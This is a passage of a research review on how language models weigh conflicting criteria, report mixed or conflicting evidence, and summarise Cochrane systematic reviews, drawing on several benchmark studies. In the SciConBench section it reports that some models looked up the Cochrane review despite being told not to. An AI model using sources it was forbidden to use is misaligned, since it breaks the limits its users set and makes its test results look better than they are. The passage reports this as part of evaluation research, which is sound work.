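Better reasoning cannot eliminate the gap, because people who agree on every score can still disagree about the winner. In 23 conflicts, four human raters agreed about which answer won on each criterion. In seven of these, raters named opposite overall winners, and in four of the seven, the raters who disagreed had given identical scores, including how strongly they preferred each answer. No calculation from those scores alone can produce both verdicts. Four cases are few, and some raters may have been careless or cared about something outside the three criteria. But raters never named opposite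 winners in the dominance cases or ties, which is what one would expect if they weighted the criteria differently.

Reasoning can still reduce the problem. A model might work out that a safety failing is trivial, or infer from a user's earlier messages that they want a short answer. The first is a new fact about the answers, and the second is a new fact about the user. If the answers still conflict, the model needs a weighting that it can't work out by reasoning about the scores.

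### Verdicts that people reject

People may reject a verdict even when the rule supports it. To measure how often, Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to people's scores instead of a judge model's. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compare each pair of answers on the three criteria above and then give an overall preference. When the researchers applied the rule to a rater's own scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When they used the average scores of the other three raters instead, the result contradicted the rater's preference in 780 cases, or 28.8%.

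Using a single other person's scores instead of an average still gave a disagreement rate of 29.9% on a slightly smaller set, so averaging did not cause the disagreement. Even before the criteria were weighted, the raters disagreed about how well the answers did on each one. Raters who already had a favourite may also have adjusted their scores to match, which would explain part of the gap. There is less room for this with policy indicators such as road injuries than with a rating of helpfulness, but there would be plenty with an indicator such as "fairness to drivers".

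The researchers used a second dataset, HUMAINE, to find out what happens when someone declares a partial trade-off. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the dataset. People compare chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and safety, then name an overall winner. Dominance alone decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons. Where the person had named an overall winner, the rule picked the other chatbot 0.9% of the time.

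Pan and colleagues then declared that each of the four criteria deserves between 20% and 40% of the weight. Under those limits, three criteria together always outweigh the fourth, because they have at least 60% of the weight. If two criteria favor one option, one favors the other, and the fourth is tied, the comparison remains undecided, because the two might have 20% each and the one 40%. The limits settled 756 more comparisons and raised the share decided to 80.5%. People disagreed with 3.9% of these extra verdicts.

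The higher rate makes sense. A dominance verdict holds for anyone who gives every criterion some weight, so people should reject it only if they made a mistake or cared about something outside the criteria. The extra verdicts hold only for people whose weights fall within the declared limits. Someone who puts more than half the weight on trust and safety will rightly, by their own values, reject a verdict that favours the less trustworthy chatbot.

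A different declaration can protect such people. The researchers tried one that let trust and safety have up to 55% of the weight. This left 238 of the 756 comparisons undecided because trust and safety was the only criterion on the losing side. By subtraction, people had disagreed with about 6% of the verdicts withheld under this declaration and 3% of those kept. Each percentage rests on only 14 disagreements, but the difference is in the expected direction.

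An error rate of 3.9% is low enough that a developer choosing between chatbots might gladly accept it, but it is more than four times the rate for dominance, and a reader who saw only the overall rate of 0.97% would miss it. Declared weights also may not match anyone's actual weights. When Pan and colleagues inferred each MultiPref rater's limits from up to four of that person's earlier choices, 15% of the extra verdicts went against the rater. An advisor should therefore tell its user which verdicts hold under any weights and which depend on a declared trade-off.

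### Answer, ask, answer conditionally or recommend

Venugopal reaches a similar conclusion by logic, without testing any models. His trilemma between correctness, neutrality and a concrete answer is patterned on the CAP theorem, which concerns databases spread over several computers. When the connection between the computers breaks, the database must either refuse some requests or risk giving out-of-date replies. In Venugopal's trilemma, the missing criterion corresponds to the broken connection.

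Once someone adds that criterion, an answer does follow from it and the facts. The important questions are then who supplied the criterion and whether the reader can see it. Venugopal calls a reply biased if it relies on a hidden criterion, using "bias" to mean any unsupported preference, not only prejudice against a group.

He proposes four responses, which the travel question illustrates.

| Situation | Response | Travel example |
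| --- | --- | --- |
| Only one answer fits the facts | Answer | A, if it had also picked one option in 12 words |
| The user has supplied no criterion | Ask | Do you want a choice of routes or one suggestion? |
| Several criteria are plausible | Answer conditionally | A if choice and cost matter more, B if speed of reading does |
| The user needs a decision | Recommend with stated assumptions | B, assuming you are in a hurry |

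The last three situations often occur together. A user might give no criterion when several are plausible, and still need a decision by the evening. Venugopal doesn't rank the responses for such cases. For policy advice, it seems best to start with a conditional answer. Few people can say how much weight road injuries deserve before they have seen what depends on that weight, so just asking them would often get a poor reply. If the user then asks for a recommendation, the advisor can base it on whichever condition the user accepts.

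The list also helps to sort what models do. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on AI agents that do research for users, sorts their replies to vague requests into similar categories: an agent can ask a question, state an assumption and go ahead, or show no sign of having noticed the gap. GPT-6.1-sol's 119 undeclared verdicts fit none of these neatly, because the model reported the conflict and then named a winner without explaining how it chose.

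### From grading text to judging policies

The interval test applies directly to policy because it is only arithmetic. Like any weighted sum, it can't represent a veto, such as a minimum score on cost to low-income drivers. Pan and colleagues point out that vetoes need a separate rule.

The error rates don't carry over to policy advice, because the researchers created the conflicts on purpose, and the six models that failed most often are small and ran without reasoning. The labels also recorded which answer won on each criterion but not by how much. A model that counted indicators in a policy evaluation would treat a 1% fall in shop takings and a 30% rise in deaths as one loss each. It is reasonable to guess that models also tend to count indicators when the sizes are available, but TradeoffBench can't confirm it.

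Some evidence comes from decisions that look more like policy. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3.5 models to choose between ways of running an emergency department. One option always had shorter waits, and the other needed fewer opening hours in the minor injuries unit. The models answered as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, with reasoning turned off, and were not told how much weight to give each criterion.

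The results resembled those of TradeoffBench. In separate checks where one option was better on both counts, the larger model chose it every time. When there was a trade-off, it chose the same option after the order changed in only 29% to 61% of pairs, depending on the role, and it picked the first-listed option 69% to 82% of the time. The smaller model kept its choice in 19% to 26% of pairs. The study shows that these models didn't weigh the two counts consistently, but because the prompts required a choice, it doesn't test whether the models would have stated any weights.

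Boresta and colleagues also calculate the switching weight for each pair, which they call the break-even weight. Suppose one set-up has an average wait of 90 minutes and 60 opening hours a week, and another has 94 minutes and 48 hours. The researchers' scales run from 85 to 100 minutes and from 21 to 84 hours, so the option with the shorter wait is better by 4/15, or 0.27, on waiting and worse by 12/63, or 0.19, on hours. The two tie when waiting time has a weight of 0.19 / (0.27 + 0.19), about 42%. That figure would be much more useful to a hospital manager than a choice that depends on the order of the options.

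Stronger models may have the opposite fault. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave leading models and a panel of US physicians clinical cases that each had two defensible recommendations. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but they very consistently made the same choice when asked again, even in cases that sharply divided the physicians. A patient who asked twice would hear the same advice and might mistake it for a medical fact.

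The most reassuring results come from everyday advice. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, asked five models about 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. The models picked an option without stating the trade-off in at most 3% of replies. When the models had a stored note that the user preferred short, simple answers, the rate ranged from 3% for GPT-6 Luna to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

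Short answers may explain much of the difference between these studies. When TradeoffBench's judges had to answer an ordinary question with one label, they almost always named a winner, and 52 of GPT-6.1-sol's 119 undeclared verdicts contained no explanation. If so, the riskiest requests to a policy advisor are for a one-line summary or a yes-or-no answer. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies gave a model a policy's measured results and asked whether the policy had worked.

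Pan and colleagues recommend having a model score each criterion and a few lines of code apply the dominance rule or the interval test. They also recommend that the system record any added trade-off before it recalculates. A policy advisor could work the same way, with the model gathering the indicators and the code finding the switching weight.

The code's result is only as accurate as the scores it receives. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 replies on the 23 conflicts where all four raters had agreed about each criterion. Each time, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, but those scores showed no conflict. Similarly, an advisor that overlooked the losses to shops would find that the city's charge dominated having no charge, and would report a success that didn't depend on how the criteria were weighted.

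## Fact-checking models that may answer "conflicting evidence"

Fact-checking models have a narrower task than the judges on TradeoffBench because they assess one claim at a time. The evidence on a claim such as "the fictional city's charge reduced injuries" conflicts when studies disagree about injuries, regardless of how the charge affected shops. Research on these models therefore addresses how to report a single indicator accurately, not how to combine several that diverge.

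It is still relevant to policy advice because it tests what models do when they have an explicit alternative to taking a side. Sonnet and Muse, which usually gave no verdict on policy questions, did not have a "conflicting evidence" label to choose.

### Four verdicts on one claim

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. Annotators wrote the evidence on each claim as questions and answers, then chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

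The last verdict covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Some claims about mixed policy results would fall under it. "The charge brought cleaner air and fewer injuries" is true of the fictional city, but an annotator might well call it cherry-picking because it omits the losses to shops and low-income drivers.

Annotators gave the "conflicting evidence" verdict to only 6% to 8% of claims. Even with the annotators' evidence, the researchers' system, which used small models by today's standards, had an F1 score of 0.15 for conflicting claims, compared with 0.74 for refuted ones. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms.

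### Taking a side when the evidence is split

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested newer models on 150 of the conflicting claims. The models received the annotators' evidence, so none could miss one side through a poor search. Each model had to choose one of the four verdicts and state its confidence from 0 to 1.

The prompt strongly favoured "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for that verdict, told the models not to answer "refutes" just because the misleading part of a claim stood out, and gave three worked examples, all with the verdict "conflicting". Xu also included 100 claims whose evidence pointed one way, to check whether the models overused the label.

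| Model | Took a side on conflicting claims | Wrongly answered "conflicting" on one-sided claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel of three older models, majority vote | 18.7% | 17% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 18% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 5% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 4% | 79% |

The panel and Mistral took a side least often, but they also reported conflict most often where there was none. The models may therefore differ more in how readily they use the "conflicting evidence" label than in how well they read evidence. Xu also turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. Step-by-step reasoning removed almost all of the errors in Pan and colleagues' simplest test, so it might lower these rates too.

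One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a statement that wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could raise carbon dioxide levels in patients with lung disease. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. That answer is sensible for most people, but it drops the exception for those most at risk, much as a policy summary might shorten "injuries fell, except among cyclists" to "injuries fell".

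Xu then checked whether the models had missed the evidence for the other side. In a new conversation, Xu gave each model the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence contained both real support and real opposition, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Sonnet in 28 of 45. They rarely found both in the one-sided claims they had judged correctly (7.5% and 11.6%, respectively), so a tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the results.

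The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance. They found both sides in only a little over half of the claims they had called conflicting themselves, so their answers to the second question weren't reliable enough to use. The result shows that GPT and Sonnet could find the conflict when asked about it, but they may not have noticed it when they gave their verdicts.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for two open-weight models, whose internal activity differed when the evidence conflicted. It also reports that models rely too heavily on whatever evidence comes first. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised documents about different people or places with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the documents' measured influence on the summary. A model's internal activity can therefore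 reflect a conflict even when the model writes mostly about one side of it.

### How far to trust the labels

All of Xu's rates depend on whether the annotators correctly labeled the 150 claims as conflicting. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group re-annotate 100 claims, agreement on the verdicts was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable, but it covers all four verdicts, and conflicting claims are so rare that agreement on them could be much lower.

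Xu tried to measure how often this error occurs by having two reviewers independently read 20 claims and decide whether each conflict should stand or be resolved. One reviewer judged three claims to be truly conflicting and the other judged two, with none in common. Xu never completed the full audit and warns that no human check has confirmed how common the error is.

In a separate reading, nine of the 20 claims were too vague to be true or false. Four didn't specify a time period, and four used a word such as "unfair" or "life-saving" without a standard for it. "The charge worked" has both problems. To fact-check it, an advisor would have to decide what "worked" means and what period it covers before assessing whether the evidence conflicts.

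These doubts undermine the rates themselves more than comparisons between two prompts on the same claims, because any wrong labels affect both prompts.

### What the remedies achieved

Clear instructions helped most. When Xu gave the models only the names of the four verdicts and a short explanation of each, the four single models took a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. The detailed prompt cut this to 21% to 48%, and the models also made fewer false reports of conflict. When the panel had no "conflicting" option, it took a side on 89% of these claims.

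Xu also tried several ways of filtering the panel's verdicts. The filters caught more of the errors but also blocked correct answers.

| Filter | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct on one-sided claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.7% | 78% |
| Answer "conflicting" if any of the three models does | 10.0% | 67% |
| Withhold a one-sided verdict if average confidence is below 0.90 | 10.7% | 65% |
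| Answer "conflicting" if a separate model finds mixed evidence | 10.0% | 65% |
| Use both the separate model and the 0.90 threshold | 6.0% | 56% |

The first filter helped because some correct dissenting answers had been lost in majority voting. In 13 of the 27 panel errors with a complete set of votes, one model had not taken a side and the other two had outvoted it. An advisor that merges several models' answers should therefore keep the minority answer.

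In another test, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then judged the claim with that list in view. Three of the four models took a side less often, but new errors offset most of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement. It took a side on 17 fewer conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. When it still took a side on a conflicting claim, its own list included evidence against its verdict two-thirds of the time.

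### Why a confidence threshold misses these cases

The 0.90 threshold is an example of Chow's rule, which dates from work on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *c* for abstaining. If the most likely answer has probability *p*, giving it has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so it is worth answering only when *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in this form for any number of possible answers.

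*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which *c*, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.2. With that value, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. If an advisor is 70% sure that the city's charge reduced injuries, saying so has an expected penalty of 0.30, so it should abstain and take the penalty of 0.20. If it is 90% sure, the expected penalty for answering falls to 0.10, so it should answer.

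The rule would not have prevented the face-mask verdict. At a confidence of 0.96, the estimated chance of error is only 0.04, so the panel would abstain only if one error were at least as bad as 25 abstentions. The panel's confidence was also high in most of its other errors. It averaged 0.90 when the panel took a side on a conflicting claim and 0.93 when it correctly judged a one-sided claim, too close for a threshold to separate the two cases well.

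The fault is in the confidence figures, since Chow's rule requires *p* to be the true probability that an answer is right. If "conflicting" is a possible answer, split evidence should lower the probability of "refuted", and the rule would then work. The panel's confidence was fairly accurate on one-sided claims, where the panel only had to pick the right side. On split evidence, its confidence seems to have reflected how strongly one side outweighed the other, but not the chance that neither verdict was right.

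Xu also tried to get a better measure from the probabilities that gpt-oss-120b assigned to each possible next word. This failed because the model wrote a short explanation before its verdict. The explanation had already determined the verdict, so the word the model chose had a probability of almost exactly 1.

### Whether training rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess confidently because most tests reward them for it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

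"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, giving 1 point for a correct answer and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong one. With *t* at 0.8, the penalty is 4 points. A model that is 70% sure can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 points from answering, and one that is 90% sure can expect +0.5. This is Chow's rule again, with *c* equal to 1 − *t*.

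Xu suggests that the same incentive might explain why models underuse "conflicting", but could not test this without access to the models' training. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Tests like AVeriTeC give credit for a correct "conflicting" answer, so the incentive to ignore the label would have to come from its rarity or from other tests that don't offer it.

Some models also answer "not enough information" too often. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models the annotators' evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 151 of them, though that was the right verdict for only 45. Yet it correctly identified just one of the 45 claims with conflicting evidence, and a general habit of guessing can't explain both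 results.

### Conflicting and insufficient evidence

A model that answers "conflicting" or "not enough evidence" avoids taking a side, but the two problems need different fixes. If the city has only three months of injury data, an advisor can look for hospital records or wait for more data. If a model has found two good studies that disagree about injuries but reports only one, more searching won't help. It should report both and, if it can, explain why they differ.

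Further research may settle the disagreement, as it could with the conflicting studies of New York's air. Until then, an accurate advisor would report that the studies disagree. Saying "there isn't enough evidence" would wrongly suggest that nobody had studied the question.

Xu's panel could usually tell conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. It answered "conflicting" on 77% of conflicting claims and "not enough evidence" on 69% of claims that lacked evidence. But it took a side on about 17% of the claims that lacked evidence, almost the same rate as for conflicting ones, and the four single models did so on 9% to 29%. The models' tendency to take sides therefore doesn't seem specific to conflict, though these figures are rough because only 35 claims lacked evidence.

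Training can greatly improve how models handle insufficient evidence. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models to write a structured reasoning trace before answering. In the trace, the model judges each document, then names the kind of disagreement between the documents, such as conflicting opinions or outdated information. It then answers with citations, or refuses if the evidence is insufficient.

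On 736 new questions, the F1 score for refusing at the right times rose from at most 0.43 before training to at least 0.83 after it. The gain in handling disagreement was much smaller. The researchers scored whether each answer suited the kind of conflict, for example by giving a balanced summary when opinions differed. Across their longest and shortest prompts, the average score rose from about 0.74 to 0.79. Their automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on this measure, so that gain is uncertain.

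Pavlíček and colleagues tried a stricter procedure that resembles Pan and colleagues' proposal to let code derive the verdict. Two models propose quotations for or against the claim, and code checks that they are genuine. Another model, the auditor, judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side proposed it or why. The code keeps a ledger of the quotations the auditor accepts and applies a fixed rule to them. The verdict is "refuted" if they all count against the claim, "supported" if they all count in favour, and "conflicting" if there are some on each side and nothing in the evidence resolves the disagreement.

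None of the procedure's six versions got any of the 45 conflicting claims right, while a 9-billion-parameter model used alone got seven right. Only two of the procedure's 958 verdicts were "conflicting". The auditor and the code's other rules rejected about half of the proposed quotations, so claims were rarely left with quotations from both sides.

The procedure also abstained on almost half of all claims. Abstaining on a conflicting claim counted as an error, so it could score zero on the 45 conflicting claims without taking a side on all of them. The danger for a policy advisor is that strict rules for admitting studies could remove a disagreement before the code calculates a verdict.

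### Measuring balance in longer answers

An advisor usually writes paragraphs, which leave more room to describe a disagreement than a one-word verdict does. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether an answer describes the disagreement in its sources. A language model splits the answer into claims and compares each one with every source document, recording whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it.

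Suppose the city's advisor writes a report with three claims.

| Claim in the report | Documents supporting | Documents contradicting | Contradicting share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The air is cleaner | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Injuries fell | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shops lost trade | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

ConflictScore-Count is the share of claims with at least one document on each side, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. ConflictScore-Ratio is the average of the last column, about 0.28. Lower scores are better. The advisor could lower both by writing "two studies found cleaner air, but a third did not", because partial support counts as support and all three documents would then support the claim.

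Liu and colleagues asked three models for three-paragraph reports on 100 topics, using documents that disagreed. The first prompt didn't mention disagreement, the second asked for caution and all perspectives, and the third gave detailed rules for hedging and attributing claims. GPT-5.4-Mini's count score barely changed, from 0.513 with the first prompt to 0.504 with the second and 0.502 with the third. Qwen3-32B's score got worse with the detailed rules, rising from 0.539 to 0.558.

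This looks inconsistent with Xu's finding that a detailed prompt helped a great deal. Choosing a label defined in the prompt may be easier than writing a balanced report. The score may also miss real improvements. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed rules led models to write "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as separate sentences. The score can count each sentence as a one-sided claim, although a reader would see a fair account of both. A report on a mixed policy result could have the same problem, so a poor score wouldn't prove that it was slanted.

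Telling a model about specific conflicts worked somewhat better than asking for balance in general. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the researchers had four models answer from search results, then showed them the conflicts the method had found and let them answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points.

Sometimes the second answer was worse. One model correctly said that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several documents said that chewing was illegal too. The method gives every document equal weight, however reliable it is. An advisor that weighed studies this way could favor the finding of three weak studies of the city's charge over that of one good study, even if it described each study accurately.

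## Language models summarising research evidence

Medical reviewers usually handle studies of unequal quality by doing a systematic review. They search for every study that meets criteria set in advance, judge how far to trust each one, and combine the results separately for each outcome. Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, has published thousands of these reviews, and researchers now use them to test whether language models report each outcome correctly. An AI advisor has to do this before it can sensibly decide whether to combine outcomes.

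### One row for each outcome

Cochrane reviewers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials were badly run, contradicted each other, were too small to give a precise answer, or studied different people or treatments from the ones in question. They also lower it if trials with disappointing results probably went unpublished. A summary-of-findings table then gives each important outcome its own row, with the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence.

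Vellayappan and colleagues (2017) did this in *Chemoradiotherapy versus Chemoradiotherapy plus Surgery for Esophageal Cancer*, a Cochrane review of whether patients with cancer of the gullet should have surgery as well as chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The table shows three of the review's results, from two trials with 431 patients.

| Outcome | Effect of adding surgery | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
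| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death from any cause | Little or no difference | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.24) | High |
| Cancer returning in or near the gullet | Less | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.76) | Moderate |
| Death caused by treatment | More | 5.11 (1.74 to 15.02) | Low |

Surgery cut the rate at which the cancer came back nearby by about 45%, but it made death from treatment about five times as likely. In this mixed result, the harm is both the largest effect and the least certain. Cochrane reviewers use "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and "may" for low-certainty evidence, so in their wording, surgery probably delays the cancer's return but may cause more deaths from treatment.

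Deaths from any cause already include deaths from treatment, so giving each of the three rows its own weight would count deaths from treatment twice.

### Matching the reviewers' answers

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvidence, a test built from 284 findings in 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question covers a single outcome. The model reads the studies the reviewers relied on, as abstracts or full text where that is freely available, and picks one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Uncertain effect" means the reviewers analysed the results but couldn't reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means there was too little to analyse.

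The researchers tested 25 models. They included DeepSeek V3 and R1, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1 and gpt-oss-120b, several versions of Llama and Qwen, and two families of models with extra medical training, HuatuoGPT-o1 and OpenBioLLM. DeepSeek V3 did best, answering 62% of questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 got 60%. Extra medical training didn't help, and usually made a model worse.

Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each question averaged 72%. Each answered only 20 questions, so the gap between them and the best models could easily be due to chance.

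The models' accuracy depended heavily on which answer was correct. They did best on "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" or "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where all 25 did poorly, much as fact-checking models underused the label "conflicting evidence". Accuracy also rose steadily with the reviewers' certainty rating.

One test question, taken from the bottom row of the surgery table, was whether deaths from treatment are higher with surgery. Of the 24 models, 21 correctly answered yes. The question was easy because both trials had found a clear increase, from 0.8% to 9.3% in one and from 3.5% to 12.8% in the other.

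DeepSeek V3 gave the reviewers' answer 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, supported that answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The gap is probably a little exaggerated, because DeepSeek V3 also rated which answer each study supported. Two clinicians who checked a sample of these ratings agreed with them 74% of the time.

### How an uncertain finding becomes a direction

One question was whether people with HIV and cryptococcosis, a fungal infection, are more likely to develop dangerous inflammation if they start HIV drugs early rather than late. The drugs restore the immune system, which can then overreact to the infection and cause this inflammation.

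One of two studies found no statistically significant difference, and the other found a significantly higher risk with early treatment. A model inferred that the evidence suggested a higher risk and answered "higher".

The Cochrane reviewers assessed the same two studies and concluded "uncertain effect". They pointed out that very few patients had the reaction, so the confidence intervals were wide. The reaction is also hard to diagnose objectively, and the doctors who diagnosed it knew which patients had started early. The model's answer relied on the significant result without accounting for how the researchers had obtained it.

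More often, the models reported an uncertain effect as "no difference". One trial compared daily COVID testing in schools with sending pupils' contacts home for ten days. Its main ratio for symptomatic infections was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.22, so testing might have prevented up to a quarter of infections or added up to about a fifth. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", as if the trial had shown the two policies to be equally safe. The New York health department's guide to its air-quality charts contains the same mistake. This mistake can change the conclusion drawn from a mixed result.

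The models can also be too uncertain. Two trials tested whether a drug improved thinking, as judged by their doctors, in people with multiple sclerosis. One found a significant improvement (p = 0.036) and the other found a similar improvement that was not significant (p = 0.097). DeepSeek R1 called this conflicting evidence and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers pooled the two trials and found a significant improvement.

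Pooling studies can reveal an effect that no single study detected. Three trials of resuscitation by untrained bystanders each found no significant difference between continuous chest compressions and compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. The pooled ratio for survival was 1.21 in favour of continuous compressions, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.46. The model's output in this example stated that all three trials had found no difference, and gave "no difference" as the answer.

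In both cases the model compared the studies' conclusions when it should have pooled their numerical results. A few lines of code could pool the results, and could also apply a rule for weighing criteria.

Instructions did little to make the models more sceptical. Polzak and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told each model to identify the design of every study and grade the strength of its evidence. Accuracy still depended just as much on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but it cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points.

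MedEvidence has two limits that matter for policy advice. If the reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" something, the correct answer is "lower", so a model can get full marks without saying how certain the effect is. The models tested are also old, with the newest from 2025, so while the results show which mistakes to look for, current models may make fewer of them.

### Correct but incomplete

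*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task that is closer to what an advisor does. Its test, SciConBench, had 9,214 questions by October 2026, each based on a Cochrane review. The model has to find the studies on the web itself and write a one-paragraph conclusion. The main results come from 268 reviews published too late for the models to have seen them in training.

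Another language model scores each conclusion by breaking it into single facts and comparing them with the review. Correctness is the share of those facts that the review supports, reduced slightly if the review contradicts any of them. Coverage is the share of facts in the reviewers' own conclusion that also appear in the conclusion being scored. The F1 score combines correctness and coverage.

Suppose a model's paragraph contains 20 facts, of which the review supports 10 and contradicts 1. Its correctness is 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.475. If the paragraph covers 3 of the reviewers' 10 facts, its coverage is 0.30 and its F1 is about 0.37.

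Some models looked up the Cochrane review, although the prompt told them not to use it. Jung and colleagues therefore ran a "clean-room" version that blocked Cochrane pages and anything published after the review. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best clean-room score in the main test, at 0.337, down from 0.508 when it could find the review.

The team has since tested newer models on 185 reviews. It has also tested three tools that the public or doctors already use. OpenEvidence is a search tool for clinicians.

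| System | Could find the review | Correctness | Coverage | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-deep-research | No | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | No | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Google AI Mode | Yes | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Google AI Overview | Yes | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenEvidence | Yes | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

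GPT-6.1-sol improved on o3-deep-research mainly by covering more of the reviewers' conclusions, though the two models were tested on different samples of reviews. It still left out more than half of those conclusions.

When reviewers have already answered a question, a good advisor should look up their review, so the clean-room score understates how useful the advisor could be. The score matters more for a policy nobody has reviewed yet, such as a city's new traffic charge.

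The review contradicted at least one fact in 50.8% of OpenEvidence's conclusions, 56.3% of Google AI Overview's and 59.0% of Google AI Mode's. It contradicted a much smaller share of individual facts. The share was 3.0% for OpenEvidence, whose conclusions contained nearly 30 facts each, and about 6% for the two Google tools. But a single contradiction can be serious if it reverses the direction of an effect.

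The correctness scores are also lower than the models' true accuracy, because a true fact counts against a model if the review doesn't mention it. Two doctors who labelled a sample of facts agreed on 69% of the correctness labels and 83% of the coverage labels, so the coverage scores are more reliable.

### Why omissions matter most for mixed results

In Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, the lead researcher points out that a conclusion can be mostly true and still leave out facts that matter for a decision. When all the outcomes point the same way, a summary that omits some of them still gets the direction right, so the omission does limited harm. But leaving a harm out of a mixed result makes it look like a success.

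Suppose a careful review of the fictional city's charge concluded with four facts, one for each indicator. A summary that reported only the cleaner air and fewer injuries would have perfect correctness, a coverage of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67. The summary would be badly misleading, even though its F1 would be higher than any score in the table.

A model could leave out all the gains or all the losses by accident. As a rough calculation, suppose a policy has two gains and two losses, and a model has an independent 45% chance of mentioning each. It will mention all four only about 4% of the time. It will mention at least one gain and neither loss about 21% of the time, and at least one loss and neither gain equally often. Real omissions aren't independent, and a model would probably mention a headline indicator more often than a minor one. If the policy was meant to improve the headline indicators,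 the omissions will favour the policy.

Readers also find omissions harder to catch than errors. They can check a claim that shops gained trade against the city's figures, but they have no reason to look at those figures if the summary never mentions shops.

Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions closely and found that the models tended to report a few prominent outcomes, such as deaths or pain, and leave out others, such as quality of life. For example, one review concluded that programmes for children under ten with obesity may slightly improve quality of life. Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro instead reported "clinically meaningful" falls in body mass index and consistent improvements in diet and activity.

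In the same reading, the researchers also found errors in certainty and direction. Gemini 3 Pro described "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet prevents heart disease, but the reviewers rated the evidence low to very low. o3-deep-research reported that early open surgery for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve survival, while the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot may reduce deaths. The researchers call this a reversed effect, but it may partly be a difference in scope, because the model wrote about early open surgery and the review's conclusion covered clot-removal surgery in general.

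Poor searching explained only some of the failures. The researchers examined 20 logs of models at work and found mistakes in drawing the conclusion in 18 and in finding or choosing sources in six. Some models turned "very uncertain" evidence into a claim that a treatment works even after they had retrieved the review itself.

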